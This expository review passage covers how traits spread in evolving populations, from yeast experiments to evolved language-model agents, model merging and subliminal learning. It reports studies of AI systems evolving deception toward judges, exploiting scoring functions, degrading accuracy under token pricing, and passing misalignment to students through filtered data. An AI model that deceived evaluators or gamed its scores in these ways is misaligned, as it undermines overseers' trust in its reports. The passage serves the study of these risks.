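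For a trait that members either have or lack, the covariance equals

p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀)/w̄,

where *p* is the trait's frequency and *w*₁ and *w*₀ are the average numbers of copies left by members with and without it. It makes no difference to the formula why the members with the trait left more copies. The trait may have raised their scores, it may have sat beside something else that did, or they may have been lucky. A rising frequency therefore cannot distinguish a scoring exploit from a harmless passenger.

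### A trait can fall in every subpopulation and still rise overall

In a divided population, the change in frequency has one part that comes from differences between subpopulations and another that comes from changes inside them. If the subpopulations start at equal size and copies are exact, the Price equation becomes

Δz̄ = Cov(W/W̄, Z) + average of (W/W̄)ΔZ,

where *Z* is the trait's frequency in a subpopulation, ΔZ is the change in that frequency, and *W* is the average number of copies its members leave.

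The two parts can have opposite signs. In the table, the trait becomes rarer within both subpopulations, but the subpopulation where it is common grows while the other shrinks.

| Subpopulation | Members with the trait, before | Members with the trait, after |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 80 of 100 (80%) | 114 of 150 (76%) |
| B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| Both together | 100 of 200 (50%) | 122 of 200 (61%) |

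Selection between the subpopulations adds 15 percentage points and selection within them takes away 4, for a net rise of 11. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

In a 2009 experiment, Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler produced the same pattern with two strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. One strain, the producers, released a molecule that switched on antibiotic resistance in all the cells around them. The other strain benefited from the molecule without using resources to make it. The researchers mixed the two strains in different proportions and grew each group with the antibiotic. The producers' share fell in every mixed group because the other strain grew faster. But groups that started with more producers grew much more, so the producers' share of the bacteria across all groups combined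 rose.

The effect depends on differences between groups. The researchers showed that starting each group from very few cells could create those differences by chance. If the groups stayed separate, the non-producers would keep increasing their share of each group, and the producers' overall advantage would eventually disappear. Pooling the bacteria and dividing them again can renew that advantage.

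Most divided populations of models keep every subpopulation at a fixed size. If the subpopulations are also isolated, each has the same *W*, so differences between them contribute nothing to a trait's spread, and a trait that is selected against in every subpopulation can only become rarer. Exchange allows *W* to differ, because a successful subpopulation can then place copies in the others.

A FunSearch reset empties the worse half of ten subpopulations and refills them from the better half, which can spread a trait even when selection within every subpopulation opposes it. If a slightly harmful trait fills three subpopulations, all in the better half, each of the five emptied subpopulations has a three-in-five chance of restarting from a program with the trait. On average, one reset raises the number of subpopulations with the trait from three to six. FunSearch's developers did not measure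 this effect, but it follows from the reset rule.

### How hitchhiking works

A harmful trait can hitchhike on an improvement in the same member. Suppose most programs for the 50-point problem score 130, and one contains a redundant routine that wastes time and lowers its score to 126. An edit to that program then adds 12 links, raising its score to 138. Its copies take over and every program ends up with the redundant routine, although the same edit in a program without the routine would have given 142.

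When a system copies whole members, selection can act only on each member's total score. A routine that spread with an improvement can then be removed only if an edit deletes it or the improvement arises again in a program without it. In microbes, a strongly beneficial mutation can mask a harmful one in the same genome, and recombination can separate the two (McDonald, 2019, *Microbial Experimental Evolution*).

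How much recombination helps depends on how often it separates the improvement from the routine while the improvement is spreading. If each copy of the improvement has a 10% chance per step of moving into a program without the routine, a line of copies has a 53% chance of still carrying the routine after six steps. If the chance is 50% per step, fewer than 2% of lines still carry it. Separation becomes harder as the improvement spreads, because fewer programs without the routine remain. When none are left, recombination can separate the two only if a program without the routine comes from outside the subpopulation.

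A system can also be designed to keep traits from spreading together. In Multiple-Frequencies PBT, the migration rule moves weights into slower groups without the hyperparameters that produced them, which favor short-term gains.

Traits with no effect on the score hitchhike only by luck. If 10% of programs leave stray files, the next big improvement has a 10% chance of arising in one of them. If it does, the trait spreads to every program. Otherwise, the trait disappears. Averaged over many runs, its frequency stays at 10%, but in each run either all of the programs end up with it or none do.

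That calculation assumes that the trait doesn't affect where improvements arise. A trait that makes improvements more likely will occur alongside them more often than its frequency would suggest, even if it doesn't directly raise the score. A well-studied example comes from yeast.

### Mutator genes in yeast

A mutator is a gene variant that raises the mutation rate. Most mutations are harmful or do nothing, but a mutator also produces more of the rare beneficial ones and can spread along with them.

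In *Mutator dynamics in sexual and asexual experimental populations of yeast*, Raynes, Gazzara and Sniegowski (2011) deleted a DNA-repair gene, which raised the mutation rate about 60-fold at the site they tested. They followed populations for 150 generations, starting with the deletion in about half the cells. Some populations reproduced only by division, while others also went through rounds of sex, in which recombination could separate the deletion from any beneficial mutation it had caused.

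| Population | What happened to the mutator |
|---|---|
| Asexual, two copies of each gene (diploid) | Rose in all ten, nearly reaching fixation in seven |
| Sexual, diploid | Fell toward loss in all |
| Asexual, one copy of each gene (haploid) | Fell toward loss in all ten |

The diploid mutator strain had no significant advantage at the start, but mutator cells taken from the asexual diploid populations at the end were about 9% fitter than the original ordinary strain. This is good evidence that the mutator spread by hitchhiking with beneficial mutations.

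The fall in the sexual populations matches the theory, but recombination may not have caused it. The mutator also declined in the haploid populations, which had no recombination. Sexual yeast passes through a haploid stage, when there is no second copy of a gene to mask a harmful mutation. Raynes and colleagues calculated that the mutator's harm to fitness was enough by itself to explain its decline with sex. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a trait can hitchhike under copying than that recombination stops it.

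Unselected traits could also spread this way in program search. *CodeEvolve* stores the instructions that produced each program, so instructions that encourage bold rewrites could spread with the programs that succeed, even if most of the rewrites fail.

### Separating good mutations from bad ones

Gray and Goddard (2012), in *Sex enhances adaptation by unlinking beneficial from detrimental mutations*, compared sexual and asexual yeast more cleanly. Yeast normally has to starve before it reproduces sexually, and starvation could itself affect evolution. Gray and Goddard therefore deleted two genes from their asexual strain so that it also starved and formed spores but did not recombine. They raised the mutation rate tenfold in half of the populations and used two environments. With three replicates of each combination, they followed 24 populations for about 300 generations, with 11 rounds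 of spore formation.

In a mild environment, fitness did not change measurably in any group. In a hot, salty environment, the sexual populations became 67% fitter on average and the asexual ones 6% fitter. A higher mutation rate made no significant difference to the sexual populations, but asexual populations with the higher rate ended up less fit than those with the normal rate.

The last comparison bears most directly on hitchhiking. If asexual yeast had adapted slowly only because its beneficial mutations competed with one another, extra mutations should not have made it less fit. Harmful mutations that it could not get rid of would explain the result. The evidence for this explanation is weak, however, and weaker than the evidence for the overall advantage of sex. The two asexual groups had three populations each, one of which did far worse than the others, and a comparison of the groups'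 whole histories fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Fitness also swung widely during the experiment for unknown reasons, and one sexual population died out early.

Sequencing shows hitchhiking more directly, but the results of two yeast experiments seem to conflict on how many hitchhikers are harmful. In *Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects*, Plavskin, de Biase and colleagues (2024) describe the conflict and propose a resolution.

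One of the two experiments compared sexual and asexual populations over about 1,000 generations. In the asexual populations, 78% of detected mutations reached fixation, compared with 16% in the sexual ones. Clearly harmful mutations reached fixation only in the asexual populations, which ended up less fit. The other experiment measured the effects of 116 mutations from asexual yeast individually. About 80% had no detectable effect, about 3% were harmful, and only one mutation reduced fitness by more than 1%.

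Plavskin and colleagues measured the growth of 70 yeast strains to estimate how common mutations with small effects are. The strains' ancestors had built up mutations for about 2,000 generations, largely protected from selection because each new generation on the plate came from a single colony. Each strain had only about four single-letter DNA changes, but 56% of the strains grew significantly more slowly than the original strain and 4% grew faster. The researchers' best estimate is that 7.5% of mutations slow growth by more than 1% and another 88% slow it by less.

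Both experiments could then be right. Most hitchhikers would look harmless when tested individually, but their combined effect would be large enough to hold asexual populations back. For example, twenty mutations that each lower fitness by 0.2% would lower it by about 4% together. The estimate is uncertain, because the data are compatible with anywhere from 0% to 94% of single-letter changes having no effect. But so many strains slowed down after so few mutations, which suggests that small harmful effects are common. In populations of models, testing inherited oddities one at a time could therefore miss harm that matters when added up.

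The 1,000-generation experiment also tested exchange without recombination. In six extra asexual populations, the researchers mixed two subpopulations every 90 generations, then separated them. These populations adapted no faster than unmixed ones, while sexual populations on the same schedule adapted significantly faster, so the benefit came from recombination rather than mixing alone. But the mixing was rare and involved only two large subpopulations, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from other forms of exchange.

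### Traits that come from the same change

Recombination can separate a harmful trait from a useful one only if different changes cause them. Biologists call the two traits correlated when a single change produces both.

In *Selection on plastic adherence leads to hyper-multicellular strains and incidental virulence*, Ekdahl, Salcedo and colleagues (2023) selected yeast for its ability to stick to plastic. They put a plastic bead in each culture and, every two days, moved only the cells stuck to the bead into fresh medium. They grew four sexual and four asexual populations of each of two strains, both originally from patients, for 350 to 400 generations. Control populations grew without beads.

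The yeast became better at sticking, and improved more in the sexual populations. They also became better at forming structured colonies and floating mats, which the researchers had not selected for. Growth in long filaments seemed to be a response to the shortage of nutrients instead, since it changed in similar ways with and without beads.

The researchers then injected yeast into wax moth larvae, a common test of how dangerous a microbe is. For each original strain, they compared six clones that were good at forming these multicellular structures with six that were not. Larvae given the multicellular clones died at 1.28 times the rate of the other larvae for one strain and 1.29 times for the second. Selecting yeast for sticking to plastic had therefore also made it more dangerous to an animal it had never encountered.

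The larvae experiment compared hand-picked clones rather than whole populations, so it does not show how much more dangerous the average cell became. Ekdahl and colleagues also could not determine which trait made the yeast more virulent, or whether one genetic change caused several of the traits. They did not compare the virulence of sexual and asexual yeast, but sex did not reliably hold back the other by-products. In one strain, the ability to form floating mats rose about twice as fast in sexual populations as in asexual ones. In the other strain, it rose slightly in asexual populations and stayed level in sexual ones.

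### Three models of evolving AI populations

Three studies from 2026 model how unwanted traits could spread among AI systems: a simulation, a mathematical theory, and an experiment with real language models in an artificial market. Each has a single population, and none uses recombination. They show what copying whole members can do, but provide no direct evidence about exchange between subpopulations.

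*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) represents each model as a collection of beliefs. Each belief has a true value, which may be good or bad for the world, and a signal, which determines how well it does on a test. A deceptive belief has a negative true value and a positive signal. The test measures only signals, and models with higher average signals are more likely to be copied, along with all their beliefs. A bad belief can therefore spread because its own signal is high or because other beliefs in the same model have high signals.

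A belief counted as deceptive if it had a negative value but a positive signal. When value and signal were unrelated, a quarter of all beliefs should have been deceptive at the start, and the average after selection was 34.7%. When the two matched perfectly, deceptive beliefs disappeared. In another version, beliefs were drawn from good, neutral and deceptive clusters, with only 10% from the deceptive cluster. The final share of deceptive beliefs was about 32%. The real increase was probably smaller than this suggests, because the 10% counts only the deceptive cluster, while the 32% counts every deceptive belief, including some from the neutral cluster.

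Without mutation, stronger selection made populations settle sooner, but the final share of deceptive beliefs stayed between 19% and 21% across the tested range. With no new beliefs, selection can only act on the collections that already exist. When Eicher let copied models swap some beliefs for new ones, strong selection raised the final test score from about 0.70 to 0.96, but the average true value was slightly lower than under weak selection.

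Harris considers AI systems that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each design receives. Successors can differ greatly from their designers, so the last term of the Price equation, which measures how offspring differ from their parents, can outweigh the selection term. Average fitness can then fall even though selection always favors the fitter designs.

A design's long-run success depends on its whole line of descendants. Suppose one design multiplies tenfold but its successors only replace themselves, while another multiplies fivefold and each of its successors does too. After three rounds, the first line has grown tenfold and the second 125-fold.

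A similar effect appears with ordinary random mutations. In a two-dimensional version of a formula Harris gives, a fitness peak of height 10 and only as wide as a typical mutation supports a growth rate of 3.8. A peak of height 6 and ten times as wide supports 5.4, because more of the offspring remain fit. By analogy, a program that still works after careless edits could outlast a fragile program with a higher score, and robustness to editing would then spread even though it isn't part of the score.

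Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and every design has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of copies of itself. Reaching that maximum is good only if fitness measures the right thing. If both real ability and deceiving human judges raise a design's fitness, evolution selects for both. Harris suggests that allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgment may reduce this risk, but objective tests can also have flaws, as the exploits found in program search show. The theory leaves out communication between AI systems, so in it a design cannot learn deception from another line.

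*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows an unwanted trait spreading among real language models. In the experiment, 20 agents answered arithmetic questions over 25 rounds. All of them used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to the model. Each agent started with 1,000 units and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. An agent that went bankrupt was replaced by one with a rewritten copy of a successful agent's prompt. The agents received no feedback, and nobody told them how the market worked.

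One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. Another charged one unit for each token, or piece of text, that an agent wrote. A third group had no payments, and the researchers replaced two of its agents at random each round. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
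| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, although wrong answers carried no penalty. Agents that wrote less survived longer, and writing less meant skipping the intermediate steps that lead to a right answer. One surviving prompt began "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

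Random replacement helps separate the two terms of the Price equation because it removes selection. Apart from chance, any change must then come from the rewriting of prompts. Accuracy tended to rise under random replacement, though not significantly, so rewriting alone cannot explain the collapse in the token market. Selection may even have had to overcome a tendency for rewriting to raise accuracy.

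The drop in accuracy and the drop in token use are correlated traits, not an example of one instruction hitchhiking on another. The model needs the extra text to work out the answer, so combining prompts from several agents in the token market would probably not have restored accuracy.

Pilgrim and colleagues did not connect the markets, but the early effects of migration can be estimated from their payment rules. An agent from the end of the token market, with 10% accuracy, would lose about 350 units per round in the market that fines mistakes. A typical agent from the market that fines mistakes would lose about 343 per round in the token market. Both would usually go bankrupt in the third round. Prompts would therefore be unlikely to survive in the other market unless rewriting changed them quickly, as theory predicts when local selection is much stronger than migration.

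### What exchange should do to each kind of unintended trait

No experiment has measured how exchange affects all three classes of unintended trait in populations of models. The predictions in the table come from the theory and the yeast experiments, and they assume that every subpopulation uses the same score.

| Effect of the trait on the score | When whole members are copied | When members also recombine |
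|---|---|---|
| Raises it | Spreads to every connected subpopulation | Also spreads, and can join with real improvements |
| Leaves it unchanged | Tends to reach all subpopulations or none | Stays closer to its original frequency |
| Lowers it | Spreads if the improvement beside it is worth more | Declines if recombination separates it from the improvement in time |

A scoring exploit can spread without hitchhiking, but recombination can change what it displaces. In the earlier example of an exploit that takes two edits, copies of the exploit, scoring 160, replaced a program that scored 145 through a real improvement. Recombination could instead combine the exploit and the real improvement in one program, which might score 175. That would preserve the improvement, but it would also put the exploit in a better program and make a high score harder to interpret.

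For a trait with no effect on the score, exchange mainly changes how the risk is distributed. Take ten subpopulations in which 10% of programs leave stray files. If each is isolated and makes its own breakthrough, the trait will take over one of the ten on average. If they are connected and a single breakthrough spreads to all of them, there is a 90% chance that the trait disappears and a 10% chance that every program ends up with it. The average is the same, but if the trait spreads through connected subpopulations, none is left without it to fall back on. Frequent recombination would let the breakthrough spread without the rest of the program it arose in, so roughly 10% of programs would still leave stray files.

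Exchange can either spread or remove a trait that lowers the score. Suppose one subpopulation finds an improvement in a program with a redundant routine, and that program has the highest score, 138. Exchange can then spread the routine to all the other subpopulations. But if another subpopulation finds the same improvement in a program without the routine, that program scores 142 and will replace the first. If half of all programs contain the routine and four subpopulations find the improvement independently, the chance that all four find it in a program with the routine is one in 16. It is plausible that several subpopulations will find the same improvement when the same language model writes all their edits. Recombination makes removal easier still, because a program from another subpopulation that lacks the routine can supply code to replace it, even if that program also lacks the improvement.

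Recombination is less effective at removing harmful traits in small populations. According to McDonald, selection has little effect on a mutation when population size times the size of the mutation's effect is below one. For 100,000 yeast cells, that threshold is an effect of 0.001%. For 32 models it is about 3%, and for a subpopulation of eight it is 12.5%. The rule assumes that copying is partly random, so a system that ranks members by exact scores can detect smaller differences. With noisy scores, though, many slightly harmful traits would spread or disappear as if they had no effect, and recombination would do little to remove them.

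Neither kind of exchange removes an unwanted trait that comes from the same change as a useful one. If agents survive by writing less, selection will favor writing less in every subpopulation with that payment rule, and migrants between those subpopulations will carry the same trait. Recovering the lost accuracy would require at least some subpopulations to use a score that measures it.

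## What a merged model inherits from its parents

Recombination can rid yeast of harmful mutations because offspring inherit some of their parents' genes whole and others not at all. Engineers recombine neural networks mainly by merging them, which usually blends the parents' weights. A merged model therefore tends to get a weakened version of every change that either parent learned. Whether a change still affects the model's behavior depends on the size of the change, how closely related the parents are, and the merging method.

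### Three ways to merge two models

Merging usually starts from fine-tuned models, which are copies of a general base model with further training for one purpose. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned weights gives a task vector:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base.

For example, a base model might have only three weights, (1.0, 1.0, 1.0). Training it on mathematics changes them to (1.8, 1.1, 0.6), and training the base model on Japanese instead changes them to (1.1, 0.5, 1.6). Subtracting the base weights gives the task vectors, (+0.8, +0.1, −0.4) for mathematics and (+0.1, −0.5, +0.6) for Japanese.

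Averaging takes the mean of each weight. Task arithmetic multiplies each task vector by a scaling factor λ and adds the results to the base:

θ_new = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂.

With both factors at 0.5, this is the plain average. With both at 1, the merged model gets each parent's changes at full strength.

As Akiba and colleagues explain, both methods ignore interference between the parents' changes. A method called TIES tries to reduce it in three steps:

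1. *Trim.* Keep only the largest changes in each task vector. Keeping two of the three leaves (+0.8, 0, −0.4) and (0, −0.5, +0.6).
2. *Choose a direction.* For each weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total. For the third weight, +0.6 outweighs −0.4, so the sign is positive.
3. *Average what agrees.* Average only the changes with the chosen sign. This gives (+0.8, −0.5, +0.6), which TIES adds to the base.

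| Model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics parent | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Japanese parent | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Average | 1.45 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Task arithmetic, both factors 1 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| TIES | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

Averaging leaves the third weight close to its base value because the parents moved it in opposite directions. TIES avoids this by discarding the mathematics parent's change, which is the smaller of the two. When parents conflict like this, TIES will therefore usually keep the change from the parent whose training moved the weights further.

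Engineers often combine TIES with DARE, which deletes a random share of each parent's changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. Another common method, SLERP, blends two models along an arc instead of a straight line.

### Why the parents need a shared base

Averaging two parents' weights works only if each weight does roughly the same job in both. This is rarely true of separately trained networks, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. One network's first neuron might respond to numbers and its second to verbs, while another network has them the other way round. Averaging these networks produces two neurons that each respond weakly to both numbers and verbs. Fine-tuned copies of one base model largely avoid this problem because their neurons start with the same jobs. *MERGE³* (Mencattini, Minut and colleagues, 2025) accordingly states that all the models in a merge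 must come from the same base.

A shared starting point also helps explain why adding task vectors works. After one step of gradient descent with learning rate η, the task vector for a task with loss *L* is −η∇L. Adding two such vectors gives −η(∇L₁ + ∇L₂), exactly the step that joint training on both tasks would take. In later steps, each model starts from different weights, so the sum only approximates joint training. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) develops this link between task vectors and gradients and uses it to explain both the success and the limits of task arithmetic.

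Abrantes and colleagues note that even models with a common base become impractical to merge when long, divergent training has taken them far from it. Crisostomi describes a way to average networks trained separately on the same task by first aligning their neurons. Akiba and colleagues' other approach passes data through whole layers taken from different models and does not require a common ancestor.

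### Searching for a good merge

Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI introduced their evolutionary method in 2024 because people were choosing merge settings largely by intuition. They combined a Japanese model with two English-language mathematics models, all fine-tuned from the open model Mistral 7B. Each candidate recipe had two numbers per parent, which set how many of that parent's changes to Mistral 7B to keep and how strongly to weight them. The score was the share of 1,069 mathematics problems that the merged model answered correctly while reasoning in Japanese.

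The search used CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that draws candidates around a central guess and then moves the center toward those that scored best. When searching over six numbers, it draws nine candidates per generation by default. After 1,000 candidates, the best merged model solved 52.0% of 250 new problems, compared with 9.6%, 18.4% and 30.0% for its parents. Merging the parents by the same method with commonly used settings gave 35.2%, so much of the gain came from the search. Training the parents further on the 1,069 problems brought the best of them to 43.2%.

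This kind of search takes a lot of computation because every candidate has to answer every question. Mencattini and colleagues estimated that the 1,000-candidate search would take more than a month on one consumer graphics card. They reduced the computation needed for scoring about 50-fold, in most experiments by asking each candidate only 20 questions. At 50% accuracy, a raw score from 20 questions has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which could easily hide the difference between two recipes. They therefore estimated how each candidate would do on the remaining questions by assuming that its abilities were a weighted sum of its parents' abilities. This makes selection less noisy, but the estimate could miss a fault that arises only from combining the parents and doesn't affect the answers to any of the 20 questions.

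An evolutionary search with 25 candidates and seven generations produced merged models that beat both parents by 10 to 20 points on mathematics problems in several languages. Merging an Italian model with itself brought no improvement, which suggests that the gains came from combining different parents and not from fitting the few scored questions. A model merged for four languages beat each language's specialist on a set of science questions, with the largest gain in Dutch, from 50% to 69%.

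Minut and colleagues built these methods into the Mergenetic library, which offers 19 evolutionary algorithms and six merging methods. Its example script uses a population of ten for 50 generations. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when only the mixing proportions vary, Bayesian optimization can find merges of competitive quality with far fewer evaluations than evolutionary search. Bayesian optimization works poorly on the much larger search over which layers to use and in what order.

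Another problem is that merging makes the models in a population more alike, which leaves less to combine. Abrantes and colleagues, also at Sakana AI, addressed this in 2025 with a method in which the models that answer a question correctly share a fixed amount of credit for it. If four models solve a question, each gets a quarter of the credit, but if only one model solves it, that model gets all of it. A model with a rare skill can therefore survive even if its average score is low. For each merge, the method also selects a second parent that does well on questions the first one fails.

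Merging a mathematics model with a model trained to act as an agent, using an archive of 15 models and 1,000 evaluations, produced a model that averaged 63.5% across mathematics and a web-shopping test. The better parent averaged 47.6%, and an ordinary genetic algorithm reached 60.1%. Choosing which models to pair made little measurable difference here, since the average without it was 63.0% and results varied by more than 0.5 points from run to run.

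| Study | Population | Length of search | Parents | Merged model |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Akiba and colleagues, blended weights | 9 | 1,000 candidates | 30.0% (best) | 52.0% |
| Akiba and colleagues, layer paths | 128 | 100 generations | 30.0% (best) | 36.4% |
| Mencattini and colleagues, four languages | 25 | 7 generations | 61.8% (specialists) | 72.3% |
| Abrantes and colleagues, mathematics and shopping | 15 | 1,000 candidates | 47.6% (best) | 63.5% |

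The tasks differ, so the percentages are comparable only within a row. None of these searches divided its population into subpopulations, but the parents came from separate training runs with different data and goals. Merging them therefore resembles exchange between specialised subpopulations that had never been in contact.

### What happens to abilities outside the score

Merging often preserves abilities that the score does not measure, because every parent contributes to the child whether or not its contribution helps. Akiba and colleagues scored their models only on mathematics in Japanese, then gave the winner nine Japanese-language tests. On the eight that did not cover mathematics, it did better than its Japanese parent on five and worse on three. The largest drop was on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy fell from 72.1% to 65.7%. Further training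 on the mathematics problems often did more damage. Retraining all the weights of one of the mathematics models lowered its average on the nine tests from 56.5 to 37.5.

Abrantes and colleagues found something similar when they merged four image generators. Three were trained mainly on English prompts and one on Japanese prompts. The search scored only images made from Japanese prompts, but the winning merged model could still follow English ones. Given the same prompt in both languages, the two images it produced were more alike than the pair from any parent.

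Even a skill that the score measures can weaken if another skill makes up for the loss. In the web-shopping experiment, the mathematics parent solved 74.2% of the mathematics problems, but the merged model solved only 40.2%. The merged model still had the best average of any method because it kept nearly all of the other parent's shopping ability.

Merging seems to do less damage than retraining to abilities that nobody is measuring. But the same blending that preserved the image generator's English would also preserve part of a parent's unwanted behavior if that behavior did not lower the score.

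### Merging models trained to be safe

In 2024, Hammoud and colleagues showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can produce an unsafe model. Later work has tried to use merging to protect safety. MergeAlign (2025) blends the task vector of a specialist model, such as one for medicine or finance, with a task vector from safety training. SafeMERGE (2025) compares the layers of a fine-tuned model with those of a safe one and merges only the layers that have moved away from safe behavior. Both methods treat safety as a single property that a model keeps or loses.

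In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when each parent has a different safety skill. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google. One learned to grade medical requests on a four-level scale of harmfulness. The other learned to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. They then merged the two using four methods, giving each parent equal weight.

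| Model | Harm level graded correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grading parent | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusing parent | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The merged models kept most of the refusal behavior but lost nearly all of the ability to grade. Their grading accuracy was below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing among four levels, which suggests that they often gave no usable grade.

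The two task vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they did not oppose each other. But the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the grading vector in every layer, and Choudhary and colleagues attribute the collapse to this difference in size. This explains the TIES result well. TIES usually keeps the sign of the larger change, as in the three-weight example, and it kept the refusal model's sign in 73.5% of conflicts. The explanation is less complete for plain averaging, which halves both vectors regardless of length. There, it is probable that half of the large refusal update was still enough to make the model refuse, while half of the small grading update was too little to produce correct grades.

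The refusing parent had trained on about 29 times as many examples as the grading parent, so the researchers retrained it on an equal number. This shrank its task vector but did not restore the merged model's grading accuracy, which was still only 10.5% with averaging and 0.4% with TIES. DARE with TIES did best, at 20.0%, but the resulting model refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks. The smaller training set also made the refusing parent less effective by itself, so the experiment changed both the size of the vector and the quality of the parent. Rescaling the original vectors to equal length before merging would better test whether size caused the loss of grading accuracy.

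The study covers one small model, one pair of skills and equal weights, so the result may not hold for larger models or better-tuned merges. But it shows that two parents with useful safety training can produce a merged model that has lost one of their skills, a loss that testing only refusals would have missed.

### Traits that pass through training data

A group of models can also pass on traits without sharing weights, if another group trains on text the first group wrote. Engineers do this deliberately in distillation, where a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher." *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that the student can pick up traits that have no apparent connection to the text. The full study appeared in *Nature* as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026).

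In one experiment, researchers instructed a copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the teacher, to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything else, then trained another copy, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

Harmful traits could pass the same way. Another teacher, a version of GPT-4.1, had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. The researchers had it write numbers and removed those with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of students with ordinary teachers. A student trained instead on the teacher's reasoning about school mathematics problems, filtered to keep only correct and harmless answers, gave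 misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

Like weight averaging, the transfer of traits from teacher to student depends on a shared base model. A student generally did not acquire the teacher's trait if the two started from different models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which passed traits to each other and probably share a starting point.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher's training changes its weights by a small amount *d*. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs then change by about *Jd*, where *J* describes how the outputs respond to each weight. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights move in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this movement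 and the teacher's original change is

d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²,

which cannot be negative. Imitating the teacher on any inputs therefore moves the student toward the teacher's weights, or at worst leaves it no closer. A student that started elsewhere has a different *J*, so the argument no longer applies.

The theorem covers one small step and does not show how strong the effect will be in practice. Two studies from June 2026 found it to be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. In open models, the effect was strongest with a medium number of added weights and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the system prompt. In one case, a student chose the wolf 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but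 only 12.9% with no system prompt. The original rate was 8.9%. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear how far this explains the results with GPT models.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction to prefer an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar shift. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the acquired preference. Directions that helped one model predict its own trait-influenced output were much less useful for predicting another model's, which would explain why traits rarely cross between models. The researchers found the effect only in LoRA training, and it required an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

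Two studies from October 2026 suggest that checking only for the teacher's exact trait, or only the training text, can miss some transfers. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how much each of 30 possible answers gained in probability when the teacher preferred one of them. In 75.3% of cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own, often a related one. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could make a student favor green.

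*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removed the teacher's text from training. The student trained on its own outputs, and the teacher influenced it only by scoring them as a judge. The student still acquired the judge's trait in 17 of 48 settings. The study detected no transfer when the judge came from a different base model.

The last result suggests that if all subpopulations share a judge built on their own base model, the judge could pass the same trait to each of them under any migration rule, even one that allows no exchange of members. This is an inference, since none of these studies used connected subpopulations.

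The risk is probably smaller in program search. When Cloud and colleagues put the teacher's output in the student's prompt instead of training the student on it, the student's preferences did not change. So programs that pass between subpopulations through prompts probably don't carry hidden traits in this way, though they can still carry visible ones, such as code that exploits the scoring function.

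### How merging differs from biological recombination

Merging, like sexual reproduction, can combine improvements from separate lineages and works best between relatives. Abrantes and colleagues compare groups of models that can merge only with one another to species. They suggest, but have not tested, that models evolving together will stay compatible, because a model that drifts too far from the others can no longer produce useful offspring.

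The main difference between genetic inheritance and weight averaging is that genes generally pass to offspring whole, while averaging blends the parents' weights. Suppose one parent has a useful change and a scoring exploit, each caused by a change of +0.8 in a different weight, and the other parent has neither. If weights were inherited like unlinked genes, a quarter of the offspring would get the useful change without the exploit, and selection could favor them if the exploit lowered the score somewhere. With equal averaging, every child gets +0.4 of both. The exploit then works in every child if it needs only +0.3 and in none if it needs at least +0.5, and the same is true of the useful change. Raising the scaling factors can restore a useful change that has become too weak, but it also strengthens the exploit.

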